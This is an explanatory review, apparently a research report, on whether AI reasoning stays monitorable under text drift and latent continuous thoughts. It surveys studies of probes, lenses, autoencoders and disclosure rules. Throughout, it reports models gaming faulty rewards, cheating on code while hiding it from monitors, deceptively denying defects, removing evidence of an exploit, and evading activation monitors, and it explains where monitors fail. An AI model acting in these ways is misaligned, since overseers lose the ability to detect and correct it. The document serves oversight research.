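A model with continuous thoughts satisfies the rule automatically, because a grader can't read its reasoning. But the rule is meant to keep reasoning useful as evidence, and continuous thoughts provide no readable evidence to protect. Training also puts more direct pressure on Coconut's thoughts than on ungraded text, because gradients flow back through them (section 5).

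### When the reward itself is wrong

Ungraded reasoning can also mislead a monitor when the reward for the *answer* is faulty. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on tasks whose rewards contradicted the instructions:

| Instruction to the model | What earned the reward |
|---|---|
| Keep the answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
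| Score two responses that people had rated equally good | Favouring the one from Google's Gemini |
| Write correct code | Passing some tests but failing at least one |

They also trained control models with correct rewards. By the end of training, the models with faulty rewards followed the reward instead of the instruction in 87 per cent of their outputs on average, compared with 5 per cent for the controls. A monitor given the question, the intended aim and the reasoning caught only 18 per cent of these cases.

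The reasoning mostly discussed the stated task. A model would plan to stay within the word limit and then write up to three times too much. In some runs on the coding task, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". The longer texts were in ordinary English, so they would have passed a test for garbled language.

The text could still influence the output. When Yan and Hewitt gave reasoning from the word-limit task to a model that hadn't been through this training, that model often exceeded the limit too. The reasoning listed many topics to cover, which led to a long answer without any stated intention to write one.

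Their remedy, reward description training, makes the model state what the reward favours:

1. During a first training run, collect outputs and their scores, and select the questions on which the scores varied most.
2. Ask another language model for eight descriptions of what the reward seems to favour. Keep the one that most improves an untrained model's score when added to its prompt.
3. Start training again from the original model, with the description in the prompt for half of the attempts. Train the model to produce the high-scoring attempts without seeing the description.

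The models then wrote sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution", and the monitor caught 85 per cent of the cases. Two scores that also count false alarms rose, one from 0.13 to 0.37 and the other from 0.17 to 0.59. The models still followed the faulty reward in 79 per cent of their outputs, so the method mainly makes the problem visible. It also requires a second training run, and on the judging task it led the monitor to flag more of the correctly trained models.

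This method avoids the conflict over grading because the reward still depends only on the output. The developer influences the reasoning by changing what the model reads beforehand. But the model learns to repeat the developer's description, so a wrong description could produce clear reasoning about an aim the reward doesn't favour.

The first half of the method could work for latent reasoning, since the descriptions come from outputs and scores. A developer could learn that a reward favours broken code even if the model writes nothing before its answer. The second half needs written reasoning. Without it, a monitor checking a particular answer would have no statement of the aim to read.

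### Restoring information to the text

Anwar and colleagues tried to repair reasoning that had already become less informative. Their method rewards reasoning that helps to predict the output:

reward = [log P(output | question, own reasoning) − log (average P(output | question, each reasoning text))] / output length

Suppose a model answers the glove question of section 1 four times, and one attempt ends in the single token "B". The model gives B a probability of 0.9 after that attempt's reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average of the four probabilities is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If B has a probability of 0.9 after all four, the reward is 0, because this attempt's reasoning makes B no more likely than the others' reasoning does.

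A model could also earn this reward with a code, such as starting its reasoning with "lamp" whenever it is about to choose B. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far training can change the outputs that follow a given text. This addresses the main weakness of the KL penalty, because it penalizes giving a familiar word a new meaning if that changes what the model does after reading the word. They also cap the reward so that training concentrates on the least informative three-quarters of the texts.

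They tested the method on three models, each degraded in a different way. One had been through the length training described above. Another had learned to cheat on programming tasks while hiding this from a monitor. The third had read synthetic documents about monitoring and learned to deny product defects to customers without making the plan clear in its reasoning.

| Cause of the damage | Result of the repair |
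|---|---|
| Length penalty | Recovered 56% of the lost score on science questions, 42% on a broad exam and 24% on contest mathematics |
| Training against a monitor | Share of cheating caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4% |
| Documents about monitoring | Share of deceptive denials caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1% |

The first model kept between 72 and 82 per cent of its token savings. The other two also behaved better, with cheating falling from 86.3 to 26.6 per cent of outputs and denials from 55.6 to 24.5 per cent. These declines make the gains harder to interpret, because the remaining cases may be different and more obvious.

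The claim in the paper's abstract that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability is too generous. The monitor still missed more than 60 per cent of the remaining cheating, and the method recovered less than a quarter of the loss on contest mathematics. The repaired model's score on the science questions is 3.465 in an appendix, below the compressed model's 3.480 in the main text. The two scores probably come from separate rounds of grading, but the mismatch makes the recovery percentages less certain.

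The method puts direct pressure on the reasoning, so a strict rule against such pressure would forbid it. But it seems safer than grading by a monitor, since the model can't get a higher reward by making its reasoning look innocent to a particular reader. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that the model won't learn to conceal things selectively.

The method probably wouldn't reverse drift. If a model already uses "overshadow" to mean "reject", its text may predict the answer well, and the limit on changing outputs would help preserve that meaning. The three test models had lost information from their reasoning, which is a different problem from having a private vocabulary.

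The formula could also apply to vectors if the model produces different thoughts on different attempts. With Coconut or CODI, every attempt would contain the same thoughts, so the reward would always be zero. In a model that samples its thoughts, the reward might make the answer depend on them more, but it wouldn't make them readable, whereas with text the method can rely on people already knowing the language.

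### Training vectors that a decoder can write out

Latent reasoning needs a method that gives the vectors a readable form. SIM-CoT does this by training each thought so that a decoder can write out the corresponding step (section 3). *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) goes further with FLaRe, a system in which the vectors start out as compressed text.

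An encoder compresses a written arithmetic solution into eight vectors of 512 numbers each, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the solution from them. A third model learns to turn random noise into such vectors, given only the question. It does this in 20 small steps, then uses the result to answer. In the default version, the decoder exactly reproduced 96.8 per cent of unseen solutions from their encoded vectors.

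Ouali and colleagues then compared the answer the model gave from its own vectors with the answer in the decoded text. Of the versions that varied the form of the solutions, the best answered 50.7 per cent of problems correctly, while its decoded text contained the correct answer for 61.3 per cent. So for at least 10.6 per cent of the problems, an overseer would have read a solution with the right answer while the model gave a wrong one.

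The decoder writes one token at a time, so it can turn slightly faulty vectors into a well-formed solution. FLaRe's training encourages this by corrupting the encoder's input and the vectors. The corruption improves the model's accuracy, but a decoder that tolerates faulty vectors can also hide the faults from an overseer.

The decoder may also do some of the reasoning itself. It has 3 billion parameters, while the model it decodes has 1 billion. When the decoder worked from the vectors alone, its accuracy was 7 points higher than the model's. In a version where the decoder was also given the question, the gap was 13.5 points. Other differences in training could have contributed to the larger gap, but an overseer would be safer with a decoder that isn't given the question.

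Making the vectors more precise has a drawback too. With 32 vectors instead of eight, the decoder reproduced 99.4 per cent of the solutions exactly, but the model's own accuracy fell from 47.1 to 25.4 per cent because the extra detail was harder for it to generate. FLaRe's encoder also has a KL penalty, but it pulls the vectors towards random noise to keep them easy to generate. It doesn't keep them close to ordinary language, as a penalty on text can.

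The conflict over grading can return once a decoder exists. In FLaRe's final stage of training, a program checks only the answer in the decoded text and keeps the thoughts that lead to a correct one. If a developer also rewarded decoded text for seeming clear or harmless, the model could learn to produce vectors that decode into acceptable text while using other information in those vectors to answer.

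Decoded text therefore may not describe the reasoning the model used. *SCIT* (2026) makes the general point that recovering information from an internal state doesn't show that the model used it. With written reasoning, the overseer at least sees the tokens the model reads back, whereas the model never reads the decoder's translation.

Training on individual steps is still worthwhile. Jin and colleagues report that supervising the steps at the latent positions made answers follow changes in the puzzle more often in later stages of training. This is evidence that the method can strengthen the link between the intended reasoning and the answer, but researchers still need to test that link in each model.

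| Training method | Effect on drift | Effect on latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Readable examples first | Sets the starting language, which later training can change | Gives the vectors a readable starting point, but reliance on the steps can fade |
| KL penalty | Slows drift but misses new senses of familiar words | Can keep vectors near earlier ones, but can't make them readable |
| Language-consistency reward | Reduces language mixing but misses changed meanings | Has no words to count |
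| Looser length penalty | Preserves detail at the cost of more tokens | Adds no words to continuous thoughts |
| Reasoning kept from graders | Reduces pressure to hide things but doesn't keep language clear | Protects no readable evidence |
| Reward description training | Makes faulty aims explicit but doesn't target odd language | Can reveal a faulty reward, but not whether it affected a particular answer |
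| Reward for informative reasoning | Restores missing information but may preserve private meanings | Might make thoughts matter more, but not make them readable |
| Training with a decoder | Not needed for ordinary text | Provides a readable version that may differ from what the model used |

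## Can reading a model's activations replace reading its text?

Reading a model's activations can only partly replace reading its text. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it runs, including its hidden states. Every model has them, so a monitor that reads activations could in principle work whether the model reasons in clear English, garbled text or continuous thoughts. But the monitor's report is an outside interpretation of a hidden state, and the model may be using information in that state that the monitor doesn't report.

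### Four ways to read a hidden state

A *probe* takes in a hidden state h and returns the probability of some property, such as the model having relied on a hint:

probability = σ(w × h + b)

Here σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights w and b to labelled examples. Probes are easy to test because researchers can check their answers against the labels on new examples. But a probe trained to detect reliance on hints won't detect sabotage. And an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

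The *logit lens* needs no training. It applies the model's own last step to a hidden state from an earlier point:

token probabilities = softmax(W × norm(h))

The function norm rescales the vector to a standard size, as the model does before it produces text. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) points out that the lens treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing. That is a poor approximation in the middle layers, and *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls the lens's failure there well documented. The tuned lens is an alternative that learns a correction for each layer.

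Different lenses can give very different readings of the same state. In an example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a model described a boot striking a sphere while avoiding the word "ball". One lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens produced only fragments of punctuation from the same state. Researchers check a lens by comparing its tokens with the steps of a known solution. They also compare the tokens with steps from unrelated problems to see how often matches occur by chance.

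A *trained decoder* is a language model that takes in a hidden state and writes text. SIM-CoT's decoder learns from written solutions (section 3), so researchers can compare its output with those solutions and with the model's own answer. A decoder can write a correct solution even when the model itself made a mistake (section 7).

*Natural language autoencoders* don't need known solutions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic. One language model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in words. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Anthropic, in *natural language autoencoders*, its plain account of the method, explains that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes.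 The verbaliser therefore earns a reward for an accurate reconstruction ĥ:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that researchers usually report how much of the variation between activations the reconstructions capture. Capturing a large share doesn't make a description true. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) note in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that a verbaliser could do well by repeating the text that produced the activation. The reward also doesn't require words to keep their ordinary meanings, so the verbaliser's language could drift for the reasons given in section 2.

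### Can the descriptions be trusted?

Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders to audit models before release. Bazzani and Mossing report that, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the autoencoders' descriptions of the model's activations suggested it was reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised an exploit and then removed the evidence, which the descriptions presented as an attempt to avoid detection. Such findings are useful leads, but there is no independent record of what the model was computing to check them against.

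Bazzani and Mossing therefore built tests with known answers, using the open model Qwen3-8B. They asked it to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of these questions, Qwen3-8B did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. In another test, the model had to look things up with a broken tool and sometimes invented a result. Some descriptions of its activations revealed the invention with phrases such as "mock license records".

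The descriptions were less useful for finding out why Qwen made a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from a description whether the mark had caused the error. Scores improved during the first 100 rounds of training but not over the next 400, and changes to the method that helped on most other tests didn't help here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

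Descriptions also include false claims. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) summarises the original results on three Claude models, where the rate of verifiably false claims about the input did not fall during training. Bazzani and Mossing reduced such errors by adding a short final phase in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can only check claims about the text, so it would not penalise a false claim about the model's motives.

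More training can make the descriptions less useful too. In a test relevant to GPT-6 Astra's unwritten reasoning (section 6), Qwen had to answer mathematics problems immediately. The share of descriptions that mentioned a plausible method rose early in training and then declined, although the reconstructions kept improving. A method may matter a lot to an auditor but contribute little to the numbers the reconstructor has to match.

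Another obstacle is that describing every token of a long transcript takes too much compute. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing averages over many positions instead. This helped reveal inventions that ran over several tokens, but it diluted information concentrated at one position.

### Written and latent reasoning under the same monitors

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) directly compared written and latent reasoning using four versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about 1 billion parameters. One version answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and two used the continuous thoughts of CODI and SIM-CoT.

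On GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, the version with written reasoning solved 61.9 per cent without hints. CODI solved 55.5 per cent, SIM-CoT 56.1 and the version that answered immediately 25.5. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, the version that answered immediately did best, with 68.3 per cent against 62.9 for written reasoning, so those questions didn't need reasoning.

Ferreira and colleagues then added hints such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint. The hints were correct. If they had been wrong, a monitor could have detected reliance just by comparing the answer with the hint, because a model would rarely arrive at a particular wrong answer by itself.

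The original latent models made poor use of hints on arithmetic. CODI's accuracy fell to 30.7 per cent when someone suggested the correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained every version to exploit hints and saved copies that relied on them to different degrees.

They compared several monitors. The simplest flagged every answer that matched the hint. Others were language models that read the visible text, in some cases with the output of the logit lens or SIM-CoT's decoder added. The last was a probe on the activations at the answer. For each layer, the probe calculates

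layer score = Σ softmax(qᵢ) × vᵢ, summed over the tokens of the answer

where qᵢ and vᵢ are two learned weighted sums of token i's activations. The first determines how much the token counts, and the second how strongly it points to the hint. The probe then combines the scores from six layers.

The measure of success, AUROC, is the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case of reliance than to a random innocent case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, the number before each arrow is for questions like those the monitor trained on, and the number after it is for a different set of questions. (Subtracting the reported changes from the reported scores on new questions gives the earlier numbers, so they may be off by 0.01.)

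| Model | What the monitor reads | Arithmetic | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | Visible text | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.71 → 0.67 |
| | Activations | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Visible text | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| | Activations | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| CODI | Visible text | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| | Text and logit lens | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.63 |
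| | Activations | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Visible text | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.79 → 0.62 |
| | Text and logit lens | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| | Text and decoder | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.80 → 0.63 |
| | Activations | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written or latent. On familiar arithmetic questions, the probe scored about 0.9 for every version, and the logit lens brought the latent models close to the one with written reasoning.

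The task mattered because written arithmetic often revealed that the model had relied on the hint. For example, it would write steps that led to 80 and then answer 60, as the hint suggested. The last step contradicted the answer in 79 per cent of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4 per cent of the others. On the commonsense questions, the model could usually write a plausible case for the hinted option. For cases where the model relied on the hint, Ferreira and colleagues also swapped in reasoning from another question, which forced a mismatch, and the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

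SIM-CoT's decoder was disappointing, although its training ties each thought to a written step. For every commonsense question, it turned each thought into a phrase beginning with "People".

The probe worked just as well on the model that didn't reason, so it probably wasn't following the reasoning. It relied mostly on the answer token, where the hint had left some trace. This result helps with detecting that behaviour, but it is weak evidence that activations can reveal how a latent model reached its answer. When Ferreira and colleagues gave a probe only the activations from the reasoning, the signal was still there, but scores on the commonsense questions were generally lower.

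The probe also did worse on new commonsense questions. Its score fell by 0.05 or 0.06 on the versions that wrote their reasoning or answered immediately, but by 0.17 on CODI and 0.25 on SIM-CoT, where it was barely better than guessing. The type of reasoning seems to have mattered here, though the experiment doesn't show why.

These were small models with short chains of reasoning. The written solutions averaged about three steps on arithmetic and two on the commonsense questions, and the latent models used six latent thoughts. In a chain of thousands of steps, a hint could change the plan early and leave little trace at the answer. Ferreira and colleagues didn't test looped models. They also had thousands of labelled cases of a behaviour they had trained into the models, while a developer worried about sabotage by a frontier model would have few real examples, if any.

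### Finding the steps inside continuous thoughts

A probe for one behaviour can't replace a chain of thought that shows the model's steps from question to answer. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tried to recover those steps from versions of Coconut and CODI built on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first cut latent reasoning short to test whether the models' answers depended on it. On two sets of logic puzzles, the answers hardly changed even with no latent reasoning, which agrees with what Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found (section 5). On arithmetic, the answers did depend on it, so the researchers looked for reasoning steps only there.

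In one problem, Carmen completes 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model must find her total time. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to each thought and kept the ten most likely tokens. They started from the answer, 70, and looked for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, then for the numbers that produce those. In Coconut's thoughts, 30, 40 and 70 each appeared as the top token, in that order.

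They found a complete valid solution in 65 to 93 per cent of correct answers, depending on the model, and in 24 to 36 per cent of wrong ones. The best of five solutions taken from other problems matched only 2 to 8 per cent of the time, so chance doesn't explain the result. For these figures, the search could use numbers from the question as well as from the thoughts. When it could use only the thoughts, the rate for correct answers fell from 93 to 65 per cent for Coconut on GPT-2, and to between 8 and 17 per cent for the other three models. Their thoughts mostly contained results, and none of the models regularly showed whether it was adding or multiplying. A monitor would often see numbers such as 30, 40 and 70 and have to work out how the model had combined them.

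Recovery got worse as solutions got longer. In an earlier version of the paper, Dilgren and Wiegreffe reported that the rate for Coconut on GPT-2 fell from 99 per cent for two-step solutions to 38 per cent for five-step solutions, while the rate for CODI fell from 85 to 20 per cent. The five-step rates are uncertain because they come from only 13 and 20 problems, respectively. The decline is still discouraging, since overseers most need help with long reasoning. Some failures came from the method, which can miss a number that takes several tokens or a valid solution that isn't on its list.

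This search only works for problems with known solutions. To avoid needing them, Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the top number at each thought and listed the calculations that could have produced it. They then changed a number in the question and checked whether the readout changed to match. If Carmen solves 6 crosswords instead of 3, the 30 should become 60. For Coconut on GPT-2, they built a complete solution for 67 per cent of correct answers when every step had to pass all three such tests, and for 93 per cent when each step had to pass only one. On the Llama model, Coconut's rate was up to 49 points lower.

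Changing the question shows that the thought depends on the number of crosswords, but not that the answer depends on the thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational. They also warn that the models may be readable because they learned from written solutions. A model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining might not store its results in a form that the logit lens can decode.

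### Blind spots in looped models

Huginn, the looped model from section 3, learned without worked examples of latent reasoning, and it has been harder to read. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave it small arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to answer immediately. They read its state after every layer with the logit lens and a "coda lens", which first passes the state through Huginn's top two layers.

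The lenses gave different readings of the same states. After the last of the four repeated layers, the logit lens returned words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens returned digits. After the first repeated layer, the logit lens returned mostly digits, while the coda lens returned words such as "answer" and "clarification". A monitor that used only one lens could mistake a state containing arithmetic for nonsense.

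Lu and colleagues also looked for steps in the expected order. If Huginn solves 2 × 3 + 1 in stages, 6 should become likely before 7. On 67 sums it got right, the intermediate result and the final answer both quickly became more likely, with the final answer ahead at first. Around the sixth loop the order reversed in most cases, which might mean the model was revising its answer. Lu and colleagues found little sign of structured latent steps but didn't rule them out.

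More loops barely helped when Huginn had to answer immediately. Its accuracy on GSM8k rose from 3.11 per cent with 4 loops to 4.93 per cent with 32, and didn't improve beyond that. When it wrote out its steps, it scored 24.87 or 38.13 per cent, depending on how strictly Lu and colleagues marked the answer's format. Huginn got only about 19 per cent of the small sums right. A model this poor at silent arithmetic may have few silent steps to find, so the result may reflect Huginn's ability more than the limits of the tools.

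Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, studied a looped model with 30 million parameters that had learned 2,000 invented facts about 200 entities. Questions required it to chain up to ten facts. The model ranked the correct answer first on 334 of 340 test questions, but the intermediate entities never appeared when Lam-Muir read its states through its own output step. Although the paper is a single-author preprint about a tiny artificial world, it is a reason not to treat an empty readout as evidence that a model took no intermediate steps.

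The logit lens also can't detect the size of a state, because it rescales the state before turning it into tokens. Since norm(2h) equals norm(h), a state and its double produce the same tokens. In many looped models, though, the next loop receives the state at its original size. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) found that this size drifted considerably in models with 44 and 129 million parameters, even though training scored the output of every loop. A single number per state can't hold much reasoning, and a probe on the unscaled state could read it, but monitoring a loop only through the model's output step would miss it.

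Researchers can test whether a model depends on a state by replacing it, a method called activation patching. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), the model follows a chain of links from a starting point. Partway through, the experimenters replace its states with states from a run that had a different starting point, then let the remaining loops finish. If the model gives the answer for that other starting point, it was using those states. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) also combines the logit lens with interventions because a clear readout is, in the paper's words, "representational rather than causal evidence".

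### Can the same tools read garbled text?

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tested this with ROT-13, a code they already knew how to read. It replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so "Albany" becomes "Nyonal". They converted the written reasoning of a 70-billion-parameter model into ROT-13 and trained the model on about 85,500 examples. Afterwards, the model reasoned in ROT-13 and answered in English. It correctly answered 72 per cent of 50 questions about the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died.

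The logit lens often showed the English word that the model was about to write in code, most clearly around layer 58. Fang and Marks used this to translate whole passages without knowing the code. They took the most likely token at each position, dropped repeats and uncertain tokens, and had a small language model turn the remaining words into a paragraph. A larger model then compared the paragraph with the original reasoning. For a question about the president in 1905, the remaining words included "Roosevelt was born New York City" and "capital Albany". The translations recovered much of the reasoning, though readouts from layer 40 were much worse.

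Probes also worked. Fang and Marks recorded the activations for a name such as "Sally Ride" and measured how closely the model's later activations resembled them. The resemblance peaked where the coded text mentioned her, most distinctly around layer 20.

This was an easy case, because ROT-13 maps every word onto one English word, and the light training probably left most of the model's internal processing of English intact. Fang and Marks warn that reinforcement learning could produce more complicated codes, along with activations that are less closely tied to English. If a model uses "overshadow" to mean "reject", a lens might show "reject" in a middle layer just before the model writes "overshadow". But the model might have formed a concept that no single English word fits, and the lens can only return single tokens.

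A natural language autoencoder could describe such a concept in a sentence, if it was trained on this kind of text. OpenAI could test both tools on o3's use of "watchers" (section 2), since its researchers already know roughly what the word means.

### A readout is not a bottleneck

Activation methods are plausibly the one safeguard that works for both drift and latent reasoning. Most of the training methods in section 7 don't transfer from one to the other, but the logit lens recovered both English from ROT-13 and arithmetic from continuous thoughts. Activations can also reveal what clear text leaves out. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, the probe outperformed the text monitor on commonsense questions even for the model that wrote out its reasoning (0.81 against 0.68). Reading activations would be useful for a model like Astra, which writes too little for a text monitor to read.

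The main objection is that a model's reasoning doesn't have to pass through the readout. Written reasoning is useful evidence because an ordinary transformer's long reasoning has to pass through the text (section 1). If the lens shows "30" in a continuous thought, the model still receives the whole vector, which may contain other information that produces the answer. Deleting a written "30" removes it from the text the model reads, but deleting the readout leaves the vector unchanged.

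This objection is sound, but it doesn't make written reasoning reliable by default. Drifted text is still a bottleneck, but that is little help to a monitor that can't understand the text. Bürger and colleagues also showed that facts can influence necessary reasoning without appearing in it. Activation patching strengthens the case for reading activations, because it can show that a model uses the decoded state. But it shows this only for the cases tested, and a monitor watching a model at work usually has to rely on the readout alone.

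A developer could make a readout into a bottleneck by having a verbaliser describe each continuous thought and a reconstructor rebuild it from the description, then feeding only the rebuilt thought back into the model. If the model could still solve its problems, the descriptions would have to contain the information it needed. But the model would then be reasoning through text again, more slowly than before, and the verbaliser and reconstructor might end up using a private code. The method therefore makes more sense as an occasional test than as a way to run the model.

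Training can also undermine activation monitors. Ferreira and colleagues cite work in which models evaded monitors of their internal states, and they leave open whether latent reasoning would still show that a model used hints after reinforcement learning. A developer who wants a probe to remain useful as evidence should avoid rewarding the model for passing it, and the same applies to monitors of written reasoning.

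Replacing text with probes would also mean losing the chance to notice something unexpected, because a probe detects only what its designers chose in advance. Someone reading a chain of thought can come across a plan to cheat that nobody had thought to look for. Natural language autoencoders are the best attempt so far to solve this problem, but their descriptions of activations still include made-up claims. Those descriptions can therefore give a reason to investigate, but they are weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

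## Could one reporting rule or safety case cover both?

One reporting rule could cover both kinds of loss, but only if it required at least two measurements. A company can calculate a model's depth before training it, but that figure stays the same if the text later drifts. A monitorability score can detect either loss, but it requires a trained model and depends on the choice of tests. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, can also cover both, although drift and latent reasoning undermine different parts of the argument.

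### Two models under two rules

Suppose a regulator adopted two rules. One caps NLS depth (section 4) at 20,000, slightly above the depth of any open-weight reasoning model that Sheffield and colleagues surveyed. The other requires a score of at least 0.7 on tests like OpenAI's, where the score is the share of real cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears.

Model A is an ordinary transformer with the design of Gemma 3 27B. Its depth is about 5,300, so it passes the first rule before training starts. Reinforcement learning then turns its reasoning into jargon without changing its depth. On the monitorability tests, an outside monitor catches 60 per cent of the real cases and clears 90 per cent of the innocent ones, so A fails with a score of 0.54. But if the company uses a sibling model as the monitor, and it can interpret the jargon and catches 85 per cent,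 A passes with 0.77.

Model B has the same layers but works through 1,000 continuous thoughts, then writes a tidy explanation in English. Its depth is about 5.3 million, so it would fail the first rule, but it might still pass the second. If most of the tests add hints to questions, and B's explanations usually mention the hints, a monitor could catch 85 per cent of the cases it should flag and clear 95 per cent of the rest. That would give a score of 0.81, even if B were also planning something that none of the tests cover.

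The company loses little when B fails because it hasn't trained the model yet, whereas it has already paid for the training when A fails.

A company could also get around the depth rule by training model A on text that model B wrote. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow model could learn dangerous skills this way that it would not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its reasoning. They suggest that companies disclose when they train one model on the output of a much deeper one.

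### What Redwood Research wants companies to disclose

Nine days after the report about Astra's architecture, Redwood Research published *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). Under this proposal, companies would report the approximate opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes internal prototypes, because a company can abandon a design more easily at an early stage. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, but they might not need to see the architecture. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to tell them if the company's account was false.

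Depth doesn't show how well a model uses its layers, so Redwood Research suggests that companies measure both how much a new design or training method improves a model's ability without written reasoning and how much it improves the model overall. Suppose the two have historically risen by equal amounts on some index of ability. If a new design adds eight points without written reasoning but only three overall, it has mostly added reasoning that a monitor can't read. This comparison could flag a model like Astra even if its depth were ordinary, but it wouldn't detect drift.

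Companies would also publish evidence on monitorability, perhaps every six months, and this would address drift. The evidence would cover training methods as well as architectures, and outside experts would check it and run their own experiments. In one kind of test, a model has a main task and a malicious side task, and tries to complete the side task without a monitor noticing. Testers start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then optimise the prompt, then train the model to hide its actions. In another kind of test, testers take real misbehaviour from a model's normal use and look for the largest step of reasoning that the model didn't write down.

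The last part of the plan is a published policy on architecture. A company would explain which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood Research also wants to know roughly how much research computing and staff each company devotes to these designs. It doesn't ask for an equivalent policy on drift, so a company could publish everything required and still have no plan for a training run that garbles the text.

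*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* would fill part of this gap. It proposes four indicators for developers to publish: how natural the reasoning text is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the reasoning helps them do so. The first indicator would reveal drift most directly. None of the four measures architecture, so the list complements a depth report. An audit in the same paper found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each disclosed less than the full set.

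### Limiting designs or testing results

Disclosure alone doesn't stop a company from training or using a model. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed a stricter rule in a forum discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. Under his rule, a company could use a model internally only if testers had tried hard to bring out its abilities and it still couldn't complete sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use any method for reading activations that the company used in practice.

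This rule doesn't favour either drifting text or latent architectures. Model A would pass if the monitor could decode its jargon, and Model B would pass if the monitor could read its vectors. A company whose model failed could improve its monitor or undo whatever had made the model harder to read.

Another participant replied that the test comes too late. By the time a company can run it, many people have spent months on the model and want to release it. They can dispute whether the testers tried hard enough, or whether the result applies to real use. Retraining the model with a different architecture would be extremely expensive, so the company would probably do a little fine-tuning and declare the problem fixed. The test also covers only the kinds of sabotage that someone thought to include, while a person reading a chain of thought may notice something no one anticipated.

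The same participant pointed out that a new architecture might do no visible harm at first. In an invented example, two designs start with a model that can do work that takes a human 4 minutes without writing anything down. That time doubles each generation with the old design and triples with the new one. The next models manage 8 and 12 minutes, a difference that might be noise. Two generations later the figures are 32 and 108 minutes, and by then the company has built its training methods around the new design.

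One objection is that a company can more easily remove a design from its next model once it has clear evidence that the design harmed monitoring. That may be true, but in the example, the evidence becomes clear only after the company has come to depend on the design.

The case for acting early is strong for architecture but doesn't apply to drift, because nobody can measure how readable a model's text will be before training it. A third participant said developers will definitely have to deal with drift, though its severity is unclear. The same participant thought architectures with unlimited serial depth were less likely to become a problem, guessing 25 per cent, but could become much more dangerous. These architectures also have a precise mathematical definition, so someone could write a workable ban. The participant who argued for acting early wanted commitments on both architecture and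 monitorability, which seems the best of these options.

### Is architecture the right thing to restrict?

After the Astra report, Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, called for several companies to commit to avoiding neuralese. Korbak, also at OpenAI then, wrote that he would love the leading companies to agree never to train a large recurrent model. The policy writer Dean Ball thought the claim that OpenAI was "doing neuralese" was false. He thought people were arguing about technical details on social media because they had no verified information, so he wanted legislation to establish independent audits. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that voluntary safety frameworks should become widely mandated standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

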